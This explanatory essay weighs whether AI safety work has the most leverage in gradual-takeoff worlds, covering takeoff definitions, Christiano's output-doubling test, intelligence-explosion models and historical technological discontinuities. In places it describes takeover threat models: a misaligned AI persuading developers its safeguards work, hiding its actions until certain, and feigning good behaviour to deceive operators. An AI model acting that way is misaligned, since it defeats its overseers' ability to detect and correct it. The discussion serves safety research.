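# The case that gradual-takeoff worlds offer AI safety work its greatest leverage

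## Background: what a gradual takeoff is

In writing on AI safety, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a *gradual takeoff*, which can be short or long, people can sell, study, misuse and learn from weaker systems before any AI exists that could overpower human institutions. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for expecting this kind of takeoff. An argument about priorities builds on his case, holding that the intermediate stages would give people chances to notice and correct problems, and that extra safety work would do the most good in such a world.

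The online textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, distinguishes takeoff, which concerns what happens after advanced AI arrives, from *timelines*, which concern when it arrives.

The start and end of a gradual takeoff are both loosely defined. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The usual end point is superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms slippery and notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, which makes the takeoff they predict look longer than it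 is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a more precise milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

### Jumps, duration and economic effect

People often conflate three questions about takeoff: whether capability rises in sudden jumps, how long the rise takes, and when its effects appear in the economy. The answer to one doesn't necessarily determine the answers to the others.

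A *jump* is a rise in capability so abrupt that no useful intermediate system comes before the dangerous one. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures breaks in a technological trend more generally, by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. If scores on a test had been rising by five points a year and a new model added fifty at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Such a break need not be a jump in the sense that matters for safety, because there may be many useful systems on either side of it. Smooth progress can also be so fast that intermediate systems exist for only a few hours, which is a jump for practical purposes. A takeoff that is gradual for a company's staff can be a jump for everyone else if the company improves its models step by step in private but releases only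 every tenth version.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, sorted takeoffs by their duration in clock time. As Sarma and colleagues recount, a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Few people in the present debate expect a takeoff Bostrom would have called slow, so a finer division is more useful. A *short gradual takeoff* lasts months, up to about a year and a half. A *long gradual takeoff* lasts several years or more. Takeoffs of two or three years fall between these categories, without sharp boundaries.

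The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is an example of a short takeoff. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI in the scenario goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in one year. That is extremely fast, but the scenario has intermediate systems throughout, and Sarma and colleagues accept that it may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

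Much of the later judgement depends on whether a gradual takeoff is short or long. Both can contain the same sequence of systems, with the same failures on display, but in a long takeoff each system is around for longer before the next one replaces it. A legislature commonly needs a year or more to pass a law, and a research team needs months to design an experiment, run it and persuade others of the result. These processes can finish several times in a long takeoff but may not finish once in a short one. Christiano's expectations have moved towards a short takeoff. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

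Economic effects come later still, because people first have to put a capability to use outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system with the capability exists, people build it into products and workflows, and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains showed across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm around one.

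### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Christiano proposed using economic statistics to judge whether a takeoff is slow. By his definition, it is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

A "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take average growth of about 19 percent a year, far above anything on record for the world as a whole, and doubling it in one year would take 100 percent. The test for a slow takeoff is therefore whether the world goes through a period of unprecedented growth before growth becomes even faster.

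Cotra describes fast and slow takeoff in terms of physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. On the fast view, vastly superhuman systems emerge within months of AI fully automating AI research, and they then need only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken human scientists centuries. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the feedback loop has to include chip factories, robots and the rest of the physical supply chain, which slows it. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many people who worry little about AI catastrophe, as Cotra reads them, expect no takeoff at all. They think AI that automates science would make research modestly faster, or just keep it from stagnating.

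Slow takeoff in this sense also means that AI matters sooner, if the date at which the most powerful systems arrive is held fixed. On the sudden path AI has little effect until the end, while on the gradual path it is already transforming industries years before. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that when the two paths are plotted, the "slow" curve is higher at every point. The comparison depends on holding the arrival date fixed. Someone who expects a jump may expect it next year, and someone who expects a gradual climb may think it has barely begun, so believing in slow takeoff does not by itself commit anyone to expecting large effects soon.

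The vocabulary has caused confusion. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that readers take "slow" to mean "taking longer". Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less time than a sharp one, because developers would use AI in AI development early on rather than only near the end. Raemon prefers the terms *smooth* and *sharp*. *Gradual* and *jump* work equally well, provided that *short* and *long* are used to describe the time involved.

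The doubling test can also count a takeoff as fast when AI progress has no jumps. Christiano gave a simple example in a reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose that AI can replace human labour one for one and that its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output climbs from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1 percent of human output, so the total had already grown from roughly one unit to two, and ordinary human growth pushes the increase past a doubling. The takeoff therefore barely counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, world output rises by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI progress was steady throughout.

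In the same reply, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance that the real takeoff fails his test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but he thought almost all of that chance lay in worlds that fail it narrowly. He also thought the simple case exaggerates the speed, because people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone.

### How AI research could feed on itself

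Much of the disagreement about duration concerns a feedback loop. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, so an AI that is good at it can help to build a better one, which can help to build a better one again. The mathematician I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the standard model, in which capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = kAʳ, where k is a constant and r expresses how strongly present capability feeds further progress. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential; if r equals 1, it is exponential; if r is above 1, capability rises towards infinity as a fixed date approaches. (Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real systems to follow that last curve all the way up.) Ord then adds the *generation time*, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. If every new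 system takes six months to design and train, ten generations take five years, however large the gain from each. Capability can therefore approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without that. The loop can also die out, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a few rounds of self-improvement do not imply sustained acceleration.

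### Misalignment, takeover and prosaic alignment

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what the people responsible for it intend. A system can be misaligned without malice, and often without malfunctioning. Developers train systems on signals they can measure, such as human ratings of answers, so a system may learn to produce whatever earns high ratings, including answers that only look right.

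*AI takeover* is the outcome in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Misalignment is the usual explanation of how it could happen, since a system that did what people intended would give control back when asked. Takeover does not require a sudden jump in capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a gap, G = C_AI − C_control, between the capability of AI and the capacity to control it. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than the capacity to control it, even if both grow smoothly. Humans may still be in control while the gap widens, because the safeguards may have started with a generous margin. But gradual progress does not protect people in itself, and any protection comes from what they do during the intermediate stages.

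*Prosaic alignment*, Christiano's term, is work on making AI built with roughly today's methods do what people intend, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. An example is finding ways to stop current language models from gaming human ratings. The usefulness of this work depends heavily on the path AI development takes. Lessons from earlier systems have a good chance of carrying over if the dangerous systems develop from present ones by recognisable steps, but they may be of little use if a jump leads to a different kind of system.

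### Why GDP may be a poor yardstick

The doubling test is attractive because anyone can check it against published statistics. But the event that matters for safety is people losing the ability to prevent a takeover, which could happen years before output accelerates.

One reason AI could gain decisive influence before it greatly raises world output is that new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Raising world output requires AI that is cheaper than human workers in a great many jobs, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to gain decisive influence over one government or company. Growth also takes time because it requires new factories, robots, permits and supply chains, while a misaligned system might only have to persuade its developers that its safeguards work. European powers ruled large parts of the Americas and dominated the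 world's oceans by 1700, yet growth in world output picked up markedly only in the nineteenth century. The analogy is loose, but it shows that a lasting shift in power can come well before any sign of it in aggregate output.

Sarma and colleagues point out that capability could climb quickly in the laboratory while spreading slowly through the economy, so outsiders would see little of the gains until a company decided to deploy them. Such a takeoff could fail Christiano's test, which requires output to double over four years before it doubles over one, and still be gradual for people inside the company, who would have intermediate systems to study and failures to learn from. A takeoff could also pass the test without giving timely warning. An AI too expensive to transform the economy might secure its position before the four-year doubling began.

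Cotra's yardstick of physical technology has a similar weakness, since on the fast view laboratories and factories change little while software is improving fastest. People want to know whether smaller failures come before the irreversible one, whether anyone heeds them, and how many developers can still change course. These are harder to measure than GDP, and people can argue about them endlessly. A more practical indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues regard as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. This indicator has already diverged from the economic figures. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, but the evaluation organisation METR estimates, according to Lifland and colleagues, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate.

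## Setting out the argument and its premises

The argument for concentrating on gradual-takeoff worlds has no standard statement. People have assembled it from Christiano's forecast and from separate claims about what extra safety work can achieve. In full, it runs like this:

1. A gradual takeoff is reasonably probable.
2. In a gradual takeoff, the dangers of advanced AI show up early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.
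3. Those intermediate systems are capable enough to help with safety research.
4. Developers and governments get several moments at which they can still change course.
5. The remaining risks are tractable, so realistic extra effort would reduce them noticeably.
6. Other people will not do all of that work anyway.

The conclusion is that an extra hour or dollar of safety work does the most good when people aim it at gradual-takeoff worlds.

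The conclusion that safety work does the most good in gradual takeoffs requires that work aimed at a sudden takeoff do less good. This is not obvious, and all six premises are about gradual takeoffs. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that a sudden takeoff would require researchers to finish the theory of alignment beforehand, with no chance to learn by trial and error. In his account, however, a single developer would control the whole process and could do everything right without lobbying any government. Helping that developer prepare might do a great deal of good.

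### Who holds which premise

The first premise comes from Christiano, who, Alexander reports, still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Its best-known opponent is the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his written debate with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky grants that every powerful system has technical forerunners but denies that they must have a proportionate effect on the world. For example, nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until an abrupt end.

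The textbook from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, illustrates the claim that dangers show early with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers now patch such weaknesses in the next version, and in a slow takeoff they could go on doing so. Christiano makes a more careful version of the claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from earlier failures. Researchers can even study in advance how an AI might behave well in order to deceive its operators. He also concedes that there may be no "fire alarm", a moment when most people agree about the danger before it is serious. Companies can build profitable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it. Yudkowsky objects that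 an AI able to hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to wait, while one certain of hiding everything would act, so intermediate systems would exist but give no useful warning.

Christiano also argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. A 2023 forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, supports this view by arguing that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, and that a fairly narrow AI could produce it. It adds that if today's assistants are safe and can help to build slightly better ones that are also safe, people can repeat the process, with each generation helping to align the next. The process depends on small steps, so a jump in capability would break it.

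Opinions differ more on whether there will be several moments to act. The forum post describes leading developers agreeing to slow down after a test reveals a dangerous capability. Alexander expects many opportunities to influence events in a gradual takeoff but "no real locus of control", because the outcome would depend on competition among many companies and governments. Christiano thinks no single act has to be decisive, since better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of risk each help somewhat. Yet he sees a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed on the danger. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his estimate.

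Tractability has the least support. The forum post's two writers say they understand this part of the case least, because it depends mostly on how hard alignment is and neither has technical expertise. Christiano holds that nobody knows how hard alignment is, since society has put so little work into it. That is a good reply to someone who is sure the problem is hopeless, but it is not evidence that the next researcher will make a noticeable difference.

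On whether others will do the work, Christiano wrote in 2022 that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the technical problems most relevant to existential risk. We can't infer from that how many people will join them once AI is visibly transforming the economy.

Christiano does not appear to have concluded himself that safety work should prioritize gradual-takeoff worlds. In 2018 he wrote that a slow takeoff would give people time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers time to respond, but that they could easily fail anyway unless they prepared in advance. This is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't rank gradual worlds above others. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he says his own research focuses on cases where almost every factor goes badly, though he accepts that much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier worlds.

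Others have drawn practical conclusions from his forecast, though not always this one. Alexander infers that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should try to settle every technical detail in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. This advice is about which kind of work suits a gradual takeoff, so someone could follow it and still think that work on sudden jumps does more good.

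### The priority calculation

For any scenario and any particular piece of extra work,

priority = probability of the scenario × added chance of a good outcome × value of that outcome.

Leverage is the product of the last two factors. If a gradual takeoff is twice as likely as a jump, and a good outcome is equally valuable in both, work on jumps takes priority only if it raises the chance of success by more than twice as much as work on gradual takeoffs does. Christiano's one-in-three figure gives roughly those odds, although a takeoff that is fast by his test isn't necessarily a jump.

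A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* used the same kind of arithmetic to ask whether AI companies should speed up. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so humanity's chance of survival is 1 percent, or zero if companies accelerate. In the other, alignment is merely tricky and a build-up of unused computing power is a major danger, so the chance is 5 percent, or 50 percent if companies accelerate. The average chance of survival is 25 percent if companies accelerate and 3 percent if they hold back. Holding back gives better odds only if the hard world is more than 45 times as likely as the other. This result depends almost entirely on the increase from 5 to 50 percent, which the commenter made up for illustration, and any calculation of this kind depends on a similar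 estimate of what the effort achieves.

When people compare leverage, they often treat every future without an AI takeover as equally valuable. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note from Forethought, accounts for differences in that value. The note compares dates for the full automation of AI research, but the same method works for takeoff speeds. Its two authors estimate that a future without AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because an early date brings more danger of extreme concentration of power. On the higher figure, work aimed at 2027 must cut the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points to match a cut of one point in 2035. The inputs are rough guesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, one author scores the 2035 future at 0.27 and the other at 0.068, a fourfold difference, though they roughly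 agree on its value relative to the 2027 future.

Some work improves the future in worlds where no takeover happens, for instance by keeping power widely shared. Its leverage rises with the chance that people avoid a takeover, because a takeover would undo the improvement. A gradual takeoff that was already fairly safe could therefore offer little leverage for more work against takeover but a lot for work on power and institutions.

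### The success curve

The same effort may add more to the chance of success in some worlds than in others. One way to model this is with an S-shaped curve,

s = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where s is the chance of a good outcome and x stands for everything that favours one, such as good research, competent institutions and luck. Mathematically, x is the logarithm of the odds of success, so adding about 0.7 to it doubles the odds. The slope of the curve is s(1 − s), which gives the rise in s for each small rise in x.

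| Chance of success beforehand | Slope | Gain from adding 0.1 to x |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 0.01 | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 99% | about 0.01 | 0.1 points |

Effort does the most good in worlds that are neither hopeless nor safe, and supporters of the argument place gradual takeoffs among them. When the chance of success is 1 percent, so many things have to go right that fixing one of them rarely changes the result, and when it is 99 percent, almost nothing is left to fix. If the chance is 50 percent in a gradual takeoff and 1 percent after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, the same small increase in the log-odds of success adds about 25 times as much to the probability of success in the gradual takeoff.

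The ranking reverses with other starting points. Suppose a gradual takeoff would go well 95 percent of the time and a jump 20 percent. The slopes are then about 0.05 and 0.16, so the same small effort raises the chance of success over three times as much in the jump. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. Since he regarded total failure as a nearly complete loss, this implies a chance of success of very roughly 80 to 90 percent. That is past the middle of the curve, where making the world safer lowers the return on further effort.

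Nobody has measured this curve. It is a convenient assumption, and safety work may not follow it. If a safeguard is useless until it is complete, for example, the first nine-tenths of the work adds nothing. The comparison also assumes that a given effort moves x equally far in every scenario. In a gradual takeoff, a researcher with capable AI assistants and real systems to test might move it much further, or hardly at all if thousands of other people are running the same experiments.

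Averages can mislead here too. Someone who gives a gradual takeoff a 50 percent chance of going well might mean that the outcome could easily go either way, or that alignment is either very easy or very hard and they don't know which. If half of the possible worlds have a 99 percent chance of success and half have a 1 percent chance, the average is still 50 percent, but the slope is about 0.01 in all of them. Extra effort then raises the chance of success by only about a twenty-fifth as much as it would if every world had a 50 percent chance. Since the difficulty of alignment is one of the largest unknowns in the subject, this weakens any argument that starts from a middling overall estimate.

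Christiano uses x differently. He advises people who think the situation looks doomed to maximise the log odds of success, so that they can take advantage of lucky breaks, and warns them against assuming that they live in an unlikely world where alignment is easy. By that measure, going from 1 to 2 percent counts for about as much as going from 50 to 67 percent, whereas the priority formula counts the second gain as 17 times larger. His rule is a guide for acting under deep uncertainty, and it gives much less reason to neglect worlds that look bad.

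### Time during takeoff and time before it

According to a related argument, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many at the company thought the safest combination was an early start to AGI followed by a slow takeoff. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders try to reconstruct the reasoning, though neither fully accepts it.

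Proponents give three reasons why time during takeoff is valuable. Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, so most of the useful work may happen then. Governments tend to regulate in response to what they can see, so they need time to draft and enforce rules after powerful systems are in use and before AGI arrives. The public also has to learn to use AI well and resist its harmful uses, which it can do only by living with it.

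From this they infer that it can be worth reaching AGI sooner in exchange for a longer takeoff. This works only if moving quickly now slows progress later. They propose that it would do so by reducing *compute overhang*, the stock of computing power that developers could use but haven't yet. If a moratorium stopped large training runs while chip production continued, developers could scale up all at once when it ended. Using the hardware as it arrives avoids that leap. They add that coordination may be easier early on, while there are only a few leading developers, all of them Western. They accept that a late start followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but claim that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely.

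*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* takes the opposite view, treating slower takeoff as more likely when AGI comes later. If that is right, hurrying shortens both the time before takeoff and the takeoff itself. A commenter on the forum post also objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and companies cannot simply choose it.

Even if the trade is available, its value depends on how much time is lost later for each month gained now. One commenter guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later. At that rate, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it. Another commenter put this ratio at ten for alignment research, which would make the pause a net loss. Neither number is based on data. Even if time during takeoff is very valuable, it does not follow that one more person's effort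 would be, since the time may be valuable because so many others will be working then.

### Safer worlds and worlds where effort does more

The claim that gradual takeoff is safer is about the chance of success before anyone adds extra effort, whereas the claim that effort does more there is about how much extra effort raises that chance. Much of the evidence people offer for the second claim supports only the first. Time to patch faults, AI help with research and governments that have recognised the danger all make a gradual takeoff safer, whether or not one more person joins the work.

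The Forethought note shows how a slower takeoff could be safer without giving safety work more leverage. Developers could use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and institutions would have longer to react. But if the risk is lower to begin with, safety work has less of it to remove, and governments and philanthropists with more warning will probably remove some of it themselves. The note therefore predicts fewer great opportunities to reduce takeover risk on longer timelines, where it also predicts a slower takeoff.

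Gradual-takeoff worlds may offer donors high leverage even if they offer individual researchers less. The note advises experienced people who can start immediately to focus on short timelines, where skilled labour is scarce and there is no time to train newcomers. Money is harder to use on short timelines, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. A slower takeoff could give donors a long time to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that are roughly as able as human ones and safely under control.

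## Estimating the chance of a takeoff without a jump

The priority calculation needs a probability for a gradual takeoff, and most attempts to estimate one start from Christiano's 2018 essay. He argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build than a better one, and that a general AI slightly worse than an extremely capable one would affect the economy and military power almost as much. If both claims hold, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time an extremely capable one arrives.

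Competition for profit strengthens the argument. Suppose a developer could spend some sum of money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano reasons that six months earlier, it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half that sum on an AI that could merely transform the world, because it would have earned six months of enormous profits. This assumes that investors can see the opportunity and that half the money buys a large part of the capability.

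Yudkowsky objects to the second step, arguing that forerunners need not have a proportionate effect on the world. Much of the exchange in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is about which past cases AI will resemble.

### Nuclear weapons and self-improvement

Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his pattern. According to Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Grace lists four features that might explain the break. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, the Manhattan Project sharply increased spending, the weapons were already worth a huge effort by the time physicists understood they were possible, and a chain reaction needs a critical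 mass of material.

AI is unlikely to repeat the middle two, since people have discussed general AI for decades and companies already spend heavily on it. A threshold is more plausible. In a nuclear pile, each split atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, but grows if it causes 1.001. Yudkowsky expects AI self-improvement to behave similarly, so a tiny technical advance could make the difference between improvements that die out and improvements that keep leading to more.

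The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction supports a jump less than it seems to. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, the reaction takes almost 700 generations to double. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but if a generation of AI systems takes months to design and train, a feedback loop that had only just crossed the threshold would grow slowly. A jump would require the loop to go far past the threshold at once, or its generations to become very short.

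Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He imagines AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after perhaps six months, and then after three. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to a year. He thinks AI would overtake human researchers when it became about as fast as they are, before it could double its capability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky answers that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour, and doubts that anyone can measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when AI matches human researchers.

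Christiano thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly became willing. His forecast of a takeoff without a jump therefore depends partly on developers continuing to use AI in their own work as it improves.

A more recent argument against a jump is that experiments take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks a catastrophic fast takeoff into conditions that must all hold. A superintelligent system must exist, have or quickly acquire the necessary knowledge, and quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world. Someone must then quickly misuse the system, or it must act harmfully itself. "Fast" here means minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk argues that learning new things about the physical world requires tests, which intelligence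 does not shorten.

In Luuk's model, a system of intelligence β picks the most productive available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, succeeding with probability r. Its chance of a productive choice is

π = β + (1 − β)r.

Even if nearly every hypothesis is a dead end (r close to zero), a system with β = 1 makes progress at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. In simulations where physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to make every available discovery, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

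This result depends on the assumption that intelligence affects only what a researcher chooses to test. A more intelligent researcher might also design quicker tests or run many at once. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, and much of AI research is digital. The model is better evidence that new physical technology will take time than that AI capability won't jump.

### Humans and chimpanzees

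Christiano considers the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a jump. The two species have similar brains, but only humans build power stations. If the gap between an extremely capable general AI and a slightly worse one were like the gap between a human and a chimpanzee, the worse one would be nearly useless, and the second step of his own argument against a jump would fail.

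He replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing science or making technology, so simple changes could produce huge gains in those abilities. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so he expects them to make such changes as soon as they can. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares evolution to a company that spends years designing brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it opened one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so much earlier.

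Yudkowsky answers that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear physics either. It selected them for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be capable of physics. Since natural selection changes only a few genes at a time, some small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have made it capable of work in many fields at once. Such changes are therefore possible, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers could come across one.

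I find nothing in Christiano's reply that excludes this.

His reply does give a reason to think a jump is less likely, because developers searching for useful changes should find the large, easy ones early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. The example shows that a jump is possible but is little evidence of how probable one is. Alexander also estimates how long the intermediate stage would last if AI history kept pace with evolution. About seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian separate humans from their chimpanzee-like ancestors, which corresponds to roughly one year of AI research since 1955. The comparison is forced, as he says, but it still implies about a year of intermediate systems.

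### A missing ingredient

A jump could also come from discovering something that general intelligence requires and today's systems lack. Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane and two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo for playing the board game Go and AlphaFold 2 for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano thinks single insights have contributed relatively little to useful AI, and that well-funded teams at the frontier have already made the easy gains. He attributes AlphaGo's lead to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard, and thinks even this moved computer Go ahead by only a few years.

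Yudkowsky doubts that heavy spending on AI in general will extend to the decisive approach. The first aeroplanes and the first atomic pile accounted for little of the world's spending on transport and weapons. Similarly, even with a trillion dollars going into AI research as a whole, someone could put a billion into the decisive approach before anyone else had put in a hundred million.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related difficulty after the debate. Whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. When the Wright brothers began, flight was fairly crowded if one counts balloons and airships, but heavier-than-air flight was not. After any jump, someone could pick a narrow enough field and say that it had been neglected. Christiano replied that new approaches usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that in important fields they attract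 serious investment well before they catch up, as solar power and deep learning did. Observers can then track the smooth progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

In a later review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky, Kosoy described how two smooth curves could still produce a very sudden takeoff. Christiano had modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², a case of the standard feedback model in which growth is faster than exponential. Kosoy proposed two such curves, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, with progress following whichever is higher. The rate of growth can jump where the curves cross, even though capability itself doesn't.

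For example, suppose time is measured in years and the curves cross at x = 1. On the old curve, capability would become infinite a year later. If the new curve follows dx/dt = 10x², this would take only a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. Intermediate systems would exist, but hardly anyone would have time to use them. Kosoy considers spurts like this plausible because humans seem to have several abilities that current AI algorithms lack. For the same reason, Kosoy expects transformative AI later than Christiano or Yudkowsky does.

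The missing ingredient might instead be generality, if an AI that passes some threshold can learn almost anything. Christiano expects developers to cross such a threshold early, accepting a slow or expensive system in return for generality, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true" but denies that it guarantees years of warning. An exciting result could attract a hundred times more computing power, and the new system might combine its generality with superhuman skills learned from large datasets. This worry is greatest if the first general system is small and cheap. If developers are already using most of the hardware they can afford, they have much less room to scale up quickly.

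### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides can keep finding examples, which Alexander calls "reference class tennis", but a count of past cases at least gives a starting point. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 technological trends. The researchers measured the size of each discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate, and called it robust if they judged that it clearly broke from the earlier trend.

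| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, 10 years or more | 20 | 16 |
| Robust, 100 years or more | 14 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 discontinuities in the last row. Besides nuclear weapons, they include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile.

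Jumps appeared in 12 of 38 trends, or 32 percent, but the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain them, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8 percent.

These percentages describe whole histories, some of them centuries long, whereas the question about AI concerns one critical period. AI Impacts also found that 1.4 percent of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. If ten major advances separated present AI from superintelligence, and each had a 1.4 percent chance of being such a discontinuity, the chance of at least one would be about 13 percent. This estimate is too high because of how the trends were selected. But a century of past progress is a very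 demanding threshold for AI, where a jump of five years' progress might skip every useful intermediate system. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or from AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, but this is only mildly reassuring for the same reason.

The history of transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Grace explains that aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one finally crossed without stopping in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. AI systems might similarly gain skill for years while remaining too unreliable to work unsupervised, then have a large effect once they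 became reliable enough, but people would still have had intermediate systems to study.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the trend people expect. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fitted the preceding growth in warships better. AI progress that feeds on itself might also follow a hyperbola, so two people who expect different trends could disagree about whether the same model was a jump.

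### What Christiano's probabilities measure

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies a general form of Christiano's test to the history of world output, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many. It identifies two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The data are sparse. Christiano had thought that failing his test would be unprecedented, and he conceded that this was wrong, though he distrusts the figures.

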